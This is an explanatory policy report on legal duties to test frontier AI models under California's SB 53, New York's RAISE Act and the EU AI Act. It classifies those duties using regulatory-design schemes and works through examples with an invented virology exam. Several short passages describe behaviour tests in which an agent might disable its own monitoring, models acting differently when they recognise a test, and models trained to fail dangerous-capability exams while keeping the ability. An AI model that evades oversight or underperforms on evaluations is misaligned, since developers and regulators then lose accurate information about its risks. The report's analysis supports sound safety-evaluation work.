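# Prescriptive, Performance-Based and Management-Based Rules for Testing Frontier AI Models

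## What a duty to test an AI model is, and which laws impose one

A testing duty is a legal obligation on the developer of an AI model to evaluate the model, or to plan, document or disclose its evaluations. Three laws impose such duties on developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. Legislators wrote these duties with rare and very large harms in mind, such as those that could result if a model helps someone make a biological weapon or escapes its developer's control. Under all three laws, the developer is expected to do most of the testing, rather than a government laboratory.

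Developers were testing their models before any legislature required it. The findings that open New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the bill that gave the RAISE Act its final form, describe published risk frameworks as an industry best practice that the major developers had set up voluntarily, but add that not all developers were providing information consistent and sufficient enough to protect the public. A company can abandon a voluntary practice at any time, but once the practice is a legal duty, an official can take the company to court for neglecting it.

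### What a model evaluation involves

A model evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or how well its safeguards hold. Take the weapons case. New York's definition of catastrophic risk covers, among other things, a model that gives "expert-level assistance" to someone who wants to make or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1420*, an online copy of the statute. California has the same definition, as the law firm Cooley points out in *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*. Suppose that a developer wants to know whether its new model could give that kind of help with a virus. (The figures that follow are invented.)

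Testers cannot responsibly ask the model for a weapon and then check whether it works, so they need an indirect test. They commission 200 questions, with answers that are not in any textbook, about the kind of practical laboratory problems a weapon maker would have to solve. Practising virologists answer 40% of these questions correctly on average.

In a first run with plain prompts, the model answers 76 questions correctly, or 38%. The score is low partly because the developer has trained the model to refuse dangerous requests. The testers therefore switch to a version without the refusal training, give it a search tool, allow it more time to reason and fine-tune it on similar questions. It then answers 110 correctly, or 55%. This effort to bring out a model's full ability is called elicitation, and here it raises the score from just below the experts' to well above it. Testers do this because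 a determined misuser may make the same effort, and a test without elicitation would understate what that person could get from the model.

Developers then compare the score with a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which they have committed to more safeguards. They usually word a threshold as a description, such as meaningful help to a person with basic scientific training, and then choose test scores to represent it. If this developer chose 50%, the plain run scores below the threshold and the elicited run scores above it. The elicited result is still not quite decisive. With a score of p = 0.55 on n = 200 questions, the standard error √(p(1−p)/n) is about 3.5 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 48% to 62%, a range that includes the threshold. The developer has to decide whether to act on the middle of that range or, to be safe, on its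 upper end.

If the developer treats the threshold as crossed, it might add filters that block dangerous answers, restrict access to the model, delay the release, or more closely guard the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). It might also pay for a more realistic test, in which some volunteers plan a harmless laboratory task with the model's help and others plan it without.

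New York's definition affects what the second group should be allowed to use. It excludes risk from information that the public can already find in much the same form without foundation models, the broad class of general AI models that includes frontier models. The relevant comparison is therefore between people who have the model and people who have ordinary web search, since a model that merely repeats what a search would find adds no risk that the statute covers. An exam score alone cannot show whether the model adds risk beyond web search, or whether it meets the rest of the definition, which requires a foreseeable and material risk that the model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. To get from 55% on an exam to a conclusion about that risk, someone has to judge who would try to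 cause such harm, what else they would need and how likely they are to obtain it.

The virus exam is a capability test, which measures what the model can do with its refusals and filters switched off. A safeguard test leaves them on and measures how hard they are to defeat, for instance by paying skilled people to extract forbidden answers and recording how long they take. A developer that reports only one of these results gives an incomplete account, because a model can score high on the virus exam and be very hard to misuse, or score low and have safeguards that fail in minutes.

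Behaviour tests examine what a model does when it has a choice. Testers might set a model to work as an agent in a simulated company, give it access to the software that monitors it, and record whether it switches the monitoring off. New York's statute makes an exception for such tests in its reporting rules. Developers must report critical safety incidents, which include a model using deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk, unless this happens in an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour. The results of behaviour tests are open to an additional doubt, because a model may act differently when it recognises that it is being tested.

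### Who must test, from when, and at what price

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains which companies it covers. A frontier developer is a company that has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. (A processor that performs 10^15 operations a second would need more than 3,000 years to do that many.) Most of the testing provisions apply only to large frontier developers, which have annual gross revenue above $500 million. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, as published by Public.Law, requires these companies to publish a frontier AI framework containing their protocols for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, and to summarise their risk assessments when they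 release a model.

The legislature chose these limits on coverage deliberately. It also acknowledged in its findings, reproduced in Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may come to pose significant catastrophic risk, and that further legislation may be needed then.

Only California's Attorney General can sue for a penalty under SB 53. The penalty clause in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* applies only to large frontier developers, and the amount depends on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million each. At the end of September 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena over incidents involving its models, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves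 Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The subpoena demands information and does not impose a penalty. His department was also monitoring the industry's compliance with California laws more broadly.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) on 19 December 2025, on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. She signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The first version combined a threshold of 10^26 operations with a minimum computing cost, and measured a developer's size by its spending on computing. The amendments kept the 10^26 threshold, dropped the cost tests and adopted California's threshold of $500 million in annual revenue, according to Cooley. The Act covers models developed, deployed or operated wholly or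 partly in New York, so it can apply to a company based in San Francisco.

The RAISE Act's duties begin on 1 January 2027, but by December 2026 New York had already set up much of what it needed to administer them. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, a compliance guide from late November 2026, confirms the start date and names the implementing body as the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), part of the state's Department of Financial Services. Large developers must register through DIGIT's portal by that date. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* describes a new centre at Binghamton University that will independently evaluate advanced AI systems and work with DIGIT to review developers' frameworks.

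New York's Attorney General, Letitia James, can seek the Act's main penalties, and on 17 November 2026 she announced a unit to lead its enforcement, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026). A large frontier developer faces up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, and the Act gives private citizens no right to sue, according to New York State Senate's *Section 1427* (2026). DIGIT can separately charge $1,000 a day for failing to file the required disclosure statement.

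The European Union's AI Act is a much wider law, and only its testing duties for the most capable models matter here. These apply to providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risks specific to such models. Article 51 presumes that a model belongs to this class if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. The European Commission can also designate a model below that line, and a provider above it can argue that its model does not belong. The classification does not depend on company revenue.

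These European duties have applied since 2 August 2025, though providers have two extra years for models that were already on the market by then. A voluntary Code of Practice gives providers one way to show that they comply. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had the power to enforce the duties with fines, through its AI Office. Article 101 caps the fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million, far more than any penalty in the two state laws.

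Illinois has passed SB 315, which imposes similar requirements from the start of 2027. The Paypers notes that it also requires an independent audit of compliance.

### Whether federal law has displaced the state laws

In the United States, a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law (pre-emption). Since 2025, the technology industry and the Trump administration have pressed for a single national standard. As of early December 2026, they had not obtained one, and federal pre-emption had not changed SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

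Congress had its clearest chance to block state AI laws in the summer of 2025, when a budget bill contained a ten-year moratorium on them, but the Senate struck it out by 99 votes to 1. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) lists this among several defeats for the industry. The executive branch then tried to block the laws on its own. Executive Order 14365, of 11 December 2025, directed the US attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and cut off states with "onerous" AI laws from part of a federal broadband fund. In March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework, and in July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a statement that some state AI laws are already "impliedly preempted". Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes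 that none of these is a statute. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, argues that neither the president nor the Commission has the authority to erase state law.

Colorado's experience suggests that legal pressure can lead a state to give up testing duties before any court finds them pre-empted. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI both sued over the state's 2024 AI Act, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced it with a law based on notices. According to the Electronic Privacy Information Center, the replacement removes "many important safety and testing requirements".

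The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) is the proposal in Congress closest to the two state laws. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026. It covers developers that train models using more than 10^26 operations. Section 9(b) would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on them in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting, which make up most of what SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover. On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised version that would instead set a federal floor, overriding weaker state laws but preserving more protective ones. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that she had not released the full text and that Obernolte had not signed on to the changes.

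Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November 2026, which improves the odds of the floor over the ban, but Congress looks unlikely to act quickly on either. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports a discussion on 1 December at which neither the Utah legislator Doug Fiefia nor Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, expected a comprehensive federal AI law within a year. Matt Schruers, who leads a technology trade group, expected some progress but doubted it would be comprehensive.

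For now, a large developer that sells its models in California, New York and Europe has to plan for all three laws. If it runs the virus exam described above, somebody has to choose the 200 questions, decide how much elicitation is enough, and set the score at which more safeguards become necessary. Whenever a law requires a test, somebody has to decide which test it is, how well it must be done and what result is acceptable. A legislature could settle these points in the statute, a regulator could settle them later, or the law could leave them to the company that wants to release the model.

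## How scholars of regulation sort rules

Regulators of food, chemicals and workplaces have long had to choose between setting detailed safety requirements themselves and leaving the details to companies. Scholars sort the resulting rules by what each one specifies and what it leaves open. Two of their schemes are useful for classifying duties to test AI models. One, from 2003, has three types of rule, and the other, from 2018, has four.

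### Rules for planning, acting and results

For a long time, scholars mostly debated two types of rule. A regulator could tell a company which equipment or procedures to use, or it could set a result and let the company decide how to achieve it. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) drew attention to a third type, in which the regulator requires the company to plan. Governments were already using it for Australian workplaces, American mines and British railways, but few scholars had asked when it works.

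Their scheme follows the order in which any organisation operates. A company plans, acts, and produces outputs. The outputs include the goods it sells and also what Coglianese and Lazer call social outputs, meaning effects on the rest of society such as pollution or injuries at work. All regulation aims to change the social outputs, but a rule can intervene at any of the three stages:

- A technology-based rule intervenes when the company acts. It specifies the technology to use or the steps to follow.
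- A performance-based rule intervenes at the output stage. It specifies the social outputs that the company must achieve or avoid.
- A management-based rule intervenes at the planning stage. The company has to produce a plan that meets general criteria, but decides for itself what the plan contains.

A technology-based rule might order a meat-processing plant to cook its sausages at a given temperature for a given time, and a performance-based rule might cap the bacteria in a sample of the finished product. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture adopted a management-based rule that requires each plant to identify the hazards in its process, choose the points at which it can control them, set a limit for each point and record whether it stays within the limit. Inspectors can review this plan and the records, but the plant does not need their approval before it starts.

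"Technology-based" is an awkward name for a rule about testing, which may prescribe steps without any particular equipment. The more common word is "prescriptive".

### The National Academies' grid, and four ways to draft one duty

The three-stage scheme groups together two very different kinds of rule about outputs. Some rules set a numerical limit, such as a cap on a factory's sulphur dioxide emissions. Others impose a general duty with no number attached, such as a requirement that employers keep their workplaces free of hazards, and employers may learn only after an accident whether they complied.

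A committee of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science and engineering, treated the second kind as a separate category in its 2018 report, *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries*. Growing interest in management-based rules prompted the committee's work, according to a 2017 essay on the project in The Regulatory Review, also titled *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries*.

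The National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, a chapter of the report, sorts rules along two dimensions. The first is whether a rule commands means (an action the company must take or avoid) or ends (a result it must achieve or avoid). The second is whether the rule is "micro", targeting one contributor to the problem, or "macro", directing the company to the whole problem. Most traffic safety rules are micro, because each addresses one factor in road deaths, such as brakes, lights, seat belts or drivers' qualifications. Combining the two dimensions gives four types of rule.

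The table sets an example of each type from the National Academies beside an invented clause about biological weapons.

| Type | National Academies' name and example | Draft testing clause |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive | Micro-means: install a particular type of valve | Before release, the developer shall run the state's 200-question virology exam on a version of the model without refusal training, with a search tool and ten attempts per question, and shall file the score. |
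| Performance-based | Micro-ends: limit sulphur dioxide emissions to certain levels | The developer shall not release a model if, in the state's laboratory-planning trial, volunteers using the model succeed more than 5 percentage points more often than volunteers using web search. |
| Management-based | Macro-means: establish and execute a safety management program | The developer shall write, follow and review each year a plan for testing its models for biological-weapon risk, including the results at which it will add safeguards. |
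| General duty | Macro-ends: keep the workplace free from recognized hazards | The developer shall not release a model that creates an unreasonable risk of helping someone make a biological weapon. |

We can apply each draft to the developer in the earlier example, whose model answered 38% of the virology questions with plain prompts and 55% with full elicitation.

Under the prescriptive draft, the developer must test the model in the way the state describes and file the score. A score of 55% is as lawful as 5%, because the clause attaches no consequence to the result. But the developer breaks the law if it files the 38% score from plain prompts, even if the model is harmless.

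Under the performance-based draft, the exam score has no legal effect. Suppose 30% of the volunteers with the model succeed in the state's trial, compared with 22% of those with web search. The 8-point gap blocks the release. The developer may then add filters, retrain the model without certain data or try any other method, including a new one. It can release the model once the gap is 5 points or less.

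The management-based draft lets the developer choose the exam, elicitation and threshold. With the score of 55%, the developer must add safeguards if its plan sets the threshold at 50%, but not if the plan sets it at 60%. A state lawyer could sue over a missing plan, or one that the developer ignored, but would struggle to challenge the choice of 60% unless the law also defined what makes a plan adequate.

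The general duty does not mention testing, but the developer would probably test anyway, because it needs to know whether a release would be unlawful, and after a disaster a court could treat the 55% as evidence. The National Academies illustrate the same effect with maintenance staff who put up wet-floor signs because their employer could be liable if someone slips. Their main example of a general duty is the clause in the US Occupational Safety and Health Act that requires employers to keep workplaces free from recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious harm.

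Applying the grid to AI requires care because a "macro" rule can be precise. US fuel economy rules set a precise average for each carmaker's fleet, but the National Academies count them as macro because they address fuel use as a whole and leave weight, engine size and aerodynamics to the carmaker. General duties usually come without a measure, but they are macro because they address the whole problem.

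The other difficulty is that the classification depends partly on how one describes the law's aim. The table treats biological weapons as the ultimate problem. If the law is aimed at catastrophic risk in general, biological weapons are only one path to catastrophe, and even the management-based draft looks narrower.

### Where the common labels do not fit

Few lawyers or engineers say "macro-means", and the labels they do use overlap. "Performance-based" is the most confusing. The National Academies listed it under both micro-ends and macro-means when they matched common labels to the grid, because some professionals use it for rules that require management programmes. "Prescriptive" is also ambiguous, because a rule that orders a company to analyse its risks and write a plan prescribes actions that the company may not replace with others.

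Writers on AI often use a different pair of terms, rule-based and principle-based regulation. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) give "Do not drive faster than 70 miles per hour" as an example of a rule and "drive at a reasonable speed" as an example of a principle. Policymakers decide what a rule requires when they draft it. With a principle, the company works out what is required when it decides how to comply, and the regulator judges afterwards whether its conduct was consistent with the principle.

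Schuett and colleagues note that other writers have called principle-based regulation performance-based, outcome-based, goal-based or management-based. Some scholars treat these names as near-synonyms, while others see real differences between them. The grid supports the second view. A cap on sulphur dioxide is performance-based but as specific as a speed limit, so it counts as a rule rather than a principle. The meat-plant regulation is management-based but sets out the steps of the required analysis in some detail. Prescriptive, performance-based and management-based clauses can therefore each be more or less specific. Principles overlap most with the grid's general duties. For example, Schuett and colleagues give "Frontier AI systems should be safe and secure" as a possible principle, and it would also be a general duty on the grid.

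Schuett and colleagues' sample rule for frontier AI is harder to classify. It requires developers to evaluate a system for dangerous capabilities before releasing it, but leaves open the choice of test, the amount of elicitation and the consequences of a bad result. The developer in the example could comply with its plain run and its score of 38%. Another version in the same work adds that the evaluation must follow a set protocol, which would bring the rule much closer to the prescriptive draft in the table. Schuett and colleagues describe a spectrum between rules and principles, and they place each requirement on it separately rather than giving a whole law one label. The National Academies also classify individual commands, since a single statute can contain many commands of different types.

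The older term "enforced self-regulation" originally meant that a company writes its own rules, the government ratifies them, and breaking them becomes an offence. Clark and Hadfield (2020), in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, treat it as another name for management-based regulation. Its original meaning is narrower, because Coglianese and Lazer count a rule as management-based whether or not the government has to approve the plan. A developer that needs no government approval for its testing plan and faces no penalty for ignoring it is far less constrained than one under enforced self-regulation.

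The meaning of "meta-regulation" is less settled. Coglianese and Mendelson, in *Meta-Regulation and Self-Regulation*, discuss it alongside self-regulation as an alternative to traditional "command-and-control" rules. Clark and Hadfield use the term for a system in which companies and regulators keep learning from experience and update the required processes and outcomes. In their sense, it describes how a regulator and an industry behave over several years. The grid has no cell for it because that behavior cannot be identified from a single clause.

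Even scholars who group the labels disagree about where "principles-based" belongs. *It runs in the family* (2010) puts principles-based regulation under "process-oriented regulation", along with management-based regulation, enforced self-regulation and meta-regulation. Clark and Hadfield treat "principles-based" as another name for performance-based. A reader told that an AI law is "principles-based" therefore still has to check the clause to see what kind of rule it contains.

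Clark and Hadfield list licensing as a separate method of regulation that can also be considered prescriptive. The National Academies treat approval in advance as a way to enforce any type of rule. The National Academies' view is more useful here, because a state could attach a licence to any of the four drafts. It could withhold permission to release a model until the developer had filed the exam score, passed the trial, submitted an acceptable plan or shown that the risk was reasonable.

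Politicians mostly speak of "guardrails" for AI. Coglianese and Crum, in *Leashes, not guardrails*, use that word for both kinds of micro rule and call management-based rules "leashes". They argue for leashes because, in their view, AI is too varied and changes too fast for fixed rules. But management-based rules for testing are hard to distinguish from prescriptive ones. For example, Coglianese and Crum list red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, among the management practices that a law could require, yet an order to red-team also names a specific action. The order would become plainly prescriptive if the law specified who should attack the model, for how long and with what tools.

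### What "performance" means when the duty is to test

A test produces information, which makes a model safer only if someone acts on it. The National Academies therefore count an order to conduct measurements, or to inspect equipment at set intervals, as a rule about means, and an order that an electrical component must pass a test for shock resistance as a rule about ends. Coglianese and Lazer similarly classify a rule that a consumer product must pass a safety test as a performance standard, because the test stands in for the social output, and a rule about the product's design features as a technology standard.

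So a duty to test concerns means, while a duty to pass concerns ends. This distinction doesn't settle the matter, because "performance" can refer to how well the test works as well as to how the model does. The plain run of the virus exam worked badly as a test, with a score 17 percentage points below that of the elicited run.

Suppose a legislature enacts this clause: "The developer's evaluation shall bring out substantially all of the model's ability to help make a biological weapon." If the goal is to prevent attacks, the clause regulates means, because it governs one step the developer takes toward safety and permits the release of a model with any score. If the goal is an accurate measurement, the same clause is performance-based, because it sets the quality of the measurement and lets the developer choose the prompts, tools and fine-tuning. A regulator could check compliance as it would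 for an emissions limit. An independent team would repeat the evaluation, and the developer would fail if the team's score exceeded its own by more than, say, 5 points.

The same developer can pass under one reading and fail under the other. If it reports 38% and the independent team gets 55%, its test is inadequate. If it reports 55%, its test is adequate, although the model is above the 50% threshold. If the clause instead banned the release of any model scoring above 50% but did not regulate elicitation, the developer could release the model after reporting 38%, but not after testing it properly and reporting 55%. A limit on the model's score is therefore of little use without some control over the quality of the test.

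The term "performance-based" is clearer if it is reserved for rules about the model, and rules about the quality of the test are called test-quality standards. Coglianese and Lazer's definition supports this usage because it ties performance to social outputs, and an accurate test score is not itself an effect on society. Test-quality standards could still arguably be called performance-based when a legislature wants reliable information for its own sake, as it may when it requires disclosure.

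### How to class a duty to disclose

Disclosure duties, such as SB 53's duty to publish a framework, are common in AI law. Coglianese and Lazer classify each disclosure rule by its purpose rather than treating disclosure as a separate type of regulation.

A legislature that wants to inform the public might make developers publish their models' virology scores, but it would still have to choose how to reach that goal. It could prescribe the wording and layout of a notice, which is a rule about means, or require developers to ensure that customers can find and understand the score, which is a rule about ends.

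The purpose may also be to make the developer's own managers more aware of the danger and more concerned about it. Coglianese and Lazer call rules with this purpose "elementary forms of management-based regulation", since a company has to gather information before it can plan. They are elementary because the company can publish the score and then do nothing about it. A full management-based rule would also require plans and procedures that respond to what the company learned.

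The National Academies take the same approach but reach slightly different results. They class disclosure that informs consumers as micro-means, and disclosure that prompts a company to address its part in the problem as macro-means. They also mention that information can help the regulator enforce its other rules. A confidential report to a state office could serve that purpose without informing the public.

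This method's weakness is that legislators often have several purposes or state none. New York's legislature complained in its findings about inconsistent information, which suggests that it wanted to inform the public. But a developer's board will also read a published score and may act on it, so two careful readers could put the same clause in different cells.

A duty to publish a testing plan has a management-based effect, whatever the legislature intended, because a developer must write a plan before it can publish one. A duty to publish the results of any tests the developer has run is much weaker, since a developer that runs no tests has nothing to publish. Neither duty obliges the developer to follow a plan, which the law would have to require separately.

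### Questions to ask of any clause

Coglianese offers a way around arguments over labels in The Regulatory Review's *Regulation’s Four Core Components* (2012). He breaks every rule down into a regulator, a target, a command and the consequences of obeying or breaking it. Combined with the distinctions above, his components suggest seven questions for classifying a testing clause:

1. What is the command? "Write a plan, publish it and follow it" contains three, which may be of different types.
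2. Whom does it bind, and what does it apply to? A pollution law can limit each smokestack or the average for the whole factory, and a testing law can likewise apply to each model or to the developer's work as a whole.
3. Does it order an action or fix a result? If it fixes a result, is that a result for the model or for the test?
4. Does it address one test or one source of danger, or the whole risk that the law is meant to reduce?
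5. Who decides what the clause leaves open, such as the choice of test, the amount of elicitation and the acceptable score?
6. If it orders disclosure, who receives the information, what is it for, and what must the developer produce first?
7. What would a developer have to do to break it, and would the penalty grow with the size of the breach?

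## Prescriptive duties: the law names the test

A prescriptive testing duty requires a developer to take a specific step but attaches no legal consequence to the result. It is a micro-means rule on the National Academies' grid. The step can be a named test, such as the state's virology exam, or a procedure related to testing, such as giving an outside evaluator access to the model for a month. Most arguments for and against prescription are about named tests.

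### Writing the full clause

The short prescriptive draft, with its 200-question virology exam, left so much open that two laboratories could obey it with the same model and file very different scores. A fuller version might read like this (the exam and its annexes are invented):

> 1. *Task set.* The developer shall ask the model all 200 questions in version 3.1 of the State Virology Examination, using the prompt in Annex A.
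> 2. *Model version.* The developer shall test the weights it intends to release, after removing refusal training by the method in Annex B. If it later changes the weights, it shall repeat the examination.
> 3. *Tools and memory.* The model shall have only the search tool and code interpreter listed in Annex C, in the versions listed there. It shall keep its reasoning from one step to the next.
> 4. *Effort.* The developer shall use the model's highest reasoning setting and allow one million tokens per attempt.
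> 5. *Attempts.* The model shall make ten independent attempts at each question. The developer shall repeat any attempt that a technical fault interrupts.
> 6. *Scoring.* A question counts as correct if at least one attempt matches the answer key.
> 7. *Date.* The developer shall finish the examination no more than 30 days before release and file the score and full transcripts at least 7 days before release.

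The scoring rule alone can decide the result. Suppose the model has a 20% chance of answering any question correctly on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. Under the rule above, the expected score is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. Averaging over all attempts gives an expected score of 20%, and requiring at least six correct attempts out of ten gives one below 1%. The short draft allowed all three scoring methods.

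Organisations that run such tests professionally specify even more. The research group Epoch AI maintains FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the page for the hardest tier, sets a limit of one million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) and requires the model to submit an answer once it has used 660,000. It also lists the exact versions of eight software libraries and limits each run of the model's code to 30 seconds on typical 2025 hardware. OpenAI's own results on the benchmark have still differed from Epoch AI's. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI may have used more powerful supporting software, more computing power or a different subset of the problems.

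### One model, two harnesses

A harness is the supporting software around a model that controls which tools the model can use and what it remembers. It can change a score more than anything else in the clause. The clearest example comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of turn-based puzzle games in which a model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the benchmark, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses and published both sets of results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* on 3 September 2026.

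The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
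| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, are the best scores from each harness and come from different reasoning settings. When both harnesses use the "high" setting, the gap is wider, at 45 percentage points. A clause that specified the games and the model but not the harness or the reasoning effort would let a developer choose among twelve lawful scores, from 17.5% to 99.9%.

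OpenAI had already explained most of the effect in July, using an earlier model. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once a conversation passed 175,000 characters. The model had to work out each game again and again. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and condensed the history, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra support the same explanation.

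A legislature choosing which harness to name has to give up some comparability or some elicitation. According to ARC Prize, the Standard harness compares models under equal conditions, while the other shows what a model can do with the features its provider built for it. The second is more relevant to a weapons exam, which needs full elicitation. But providers build different features, so a harness that brings out the most from every model is no longer the same test for every model. If the statute tells developers to use whichever harness produces the highest score, it sets a test-quality standard rather than prescribing the test.

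### The case for naming the test

A named test gives the developer certainty and makes the law cheaper to enforce, two advantages that Schuett and colleagues attribute to specific rules in general. Under the full clause, a state lawyer who knows no virology can check that the filing shows the right exam version, ten attempts per question and a test date before release. The state can also afford to repeat the test, if it can get access to the model. ARC Prize's Astra runs cost between about $17,000 and $50,000 each, much less than the maximum penalties in the California and New York laws.

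Naming the test in law also makes results comparable. After Astra's launch, many people compared its score of 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the first came from the Provider Adapter harness and the second from the Standard one. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the outlet made this comparison itself. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still an enormous gain over Sol's 7.8%. A regulator who receives filings from five developers, each using its own harness, would face the same problem.

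The most important advantage is that a developer cannot choose to test little. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford, whom TNW quotes, use the word "benchmaxxing" for re-running evaluations under different conditions until the score improves. In a test for dangerous abilities, developers have a reason to prefer a low score, since a high one may mean expensive safeguards or a delay. OpenAI investigated its low puzzle scores because they embarrassed it, but a developer with a low score on a weapons exam has much less reason to look for two settings that would triple it. The full clause requires the developer to use the known settings anyway, so it cannot just report the 38% from the plain run.

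### The case against, premise by premise

Coglianese and Crum object that a prescriptive standard requires the regulator to know in advance exactly which actions to demand, while AI developers often know more than the regulator does. In *Regulating Multifunctionality* (2025), they also compare foundation models to Swiss army knives, whose uses nobody can list in full. They accept that regulators can often write detailed specifications for a single-purpose tool, such as a scalpel or a program that classifies tumours. They also think it reasonable to put an AI-assisted car brake through the standard test for brakes.

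This is a strong argument against relying on a fixed list of tests to cover everything a general-purpose model might do. It is weaker against a single exam for a well-defined danger, which is closer to the brake test. Even such an exam is hard for specialists to get right. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted FrontierMath, yet in June 2026 Epoch AI released an update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

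Another premise is that firms train to the test. The effect can be extreme when the tasks are known. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar ARC-AGI-3 environment with a harness hand-built for it, and 0% on an unfamiliar one. Access to the questions does not always produce such a gap. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to 28 of the 48 private problems in the original Tier 4. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those 28 problems and 55% of the 20 that Epoch had withheld.

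In a weapons exam, training to the test would mean teaching the model to fail the 200 questions without losing the underlying ability. Secret questions would make that harder, but under the full clause the developer runs the exam and so has to see them. Keeping them secret would require an outside tester, and even then they could leak. ARC Prize runs its own tests and requires providers to agree not to retain the data, but it acknowledges that tasks may leak over time because it sends them through the providers' systems. It therefore releases a new version of the benchmark roughly once a year.

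The remaining worry about behaviour is that developers will tick boxes instead of using judgement. Coglianese and Crum give the example of a ban on racial variables in AI models. A developer can obey the ban while its model learns to discriminate from postcodes, and the ban may even stop the developer from checking for discrimination. Similarly, a developer that reports a 55% score on the virology exam has done its duty even if nobody has tested whether the model can help with a nerve agent. But the exam replaces judgement only if the developer would have used judgement without it. Some would have, but a developer inclined to tick boxes might have run no test at all, in which case a narrow exam is an improvement.

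### How fast a named test ages

FrontierMath scores provide a check on the objection about ageing. In July 2025, the date of Epoch's Tier 4 set, the best model scored 6.3%, according to *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025). Less than a year later, Epoch AI found that GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38%. According to TNW, OpenAI's September 2026 launch post for Astra gave a competing model, Anthropic's Fable 5.1, a score of 83% on FrontierMath.

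Epoch also had to keep repairing the test during those months. In November 2025 it raised the token budget tenfold because models increasingly ran out of tokens. In January 2026 it corrected a grading fault in one Tier 4 problem and a wording error in another, and adjusted the scores. In May, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The June update corrected 12 of the 50 Tier 4 problems and removed 7. By September, Epoch had announced a successor made of 68 unsolved problems. Astra scored 3% on it with a budget of $300 per problem, according to Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős*.

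Lawmaking is slower than this. If New York had named Tier 4 in the first version of the RAISE Act, in December 2025, the choice would have looked safe, because Google's Gemini 3 Pro, then a recent model, had scored 19%. Within months GPT-5.4 Pro had doubled that score, and when the Act's duties begin in January 2027, developers would have to run a test with known errors in 19 of its 50 problems. The European Union passed its AI Act in May 2024, but the Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2026, 27 months later. An agency can usually amend a regulation faster than a legislature can amend a statute, but a US agency normally has to publish a draft and answer comments on it first, which often takes more than a year.

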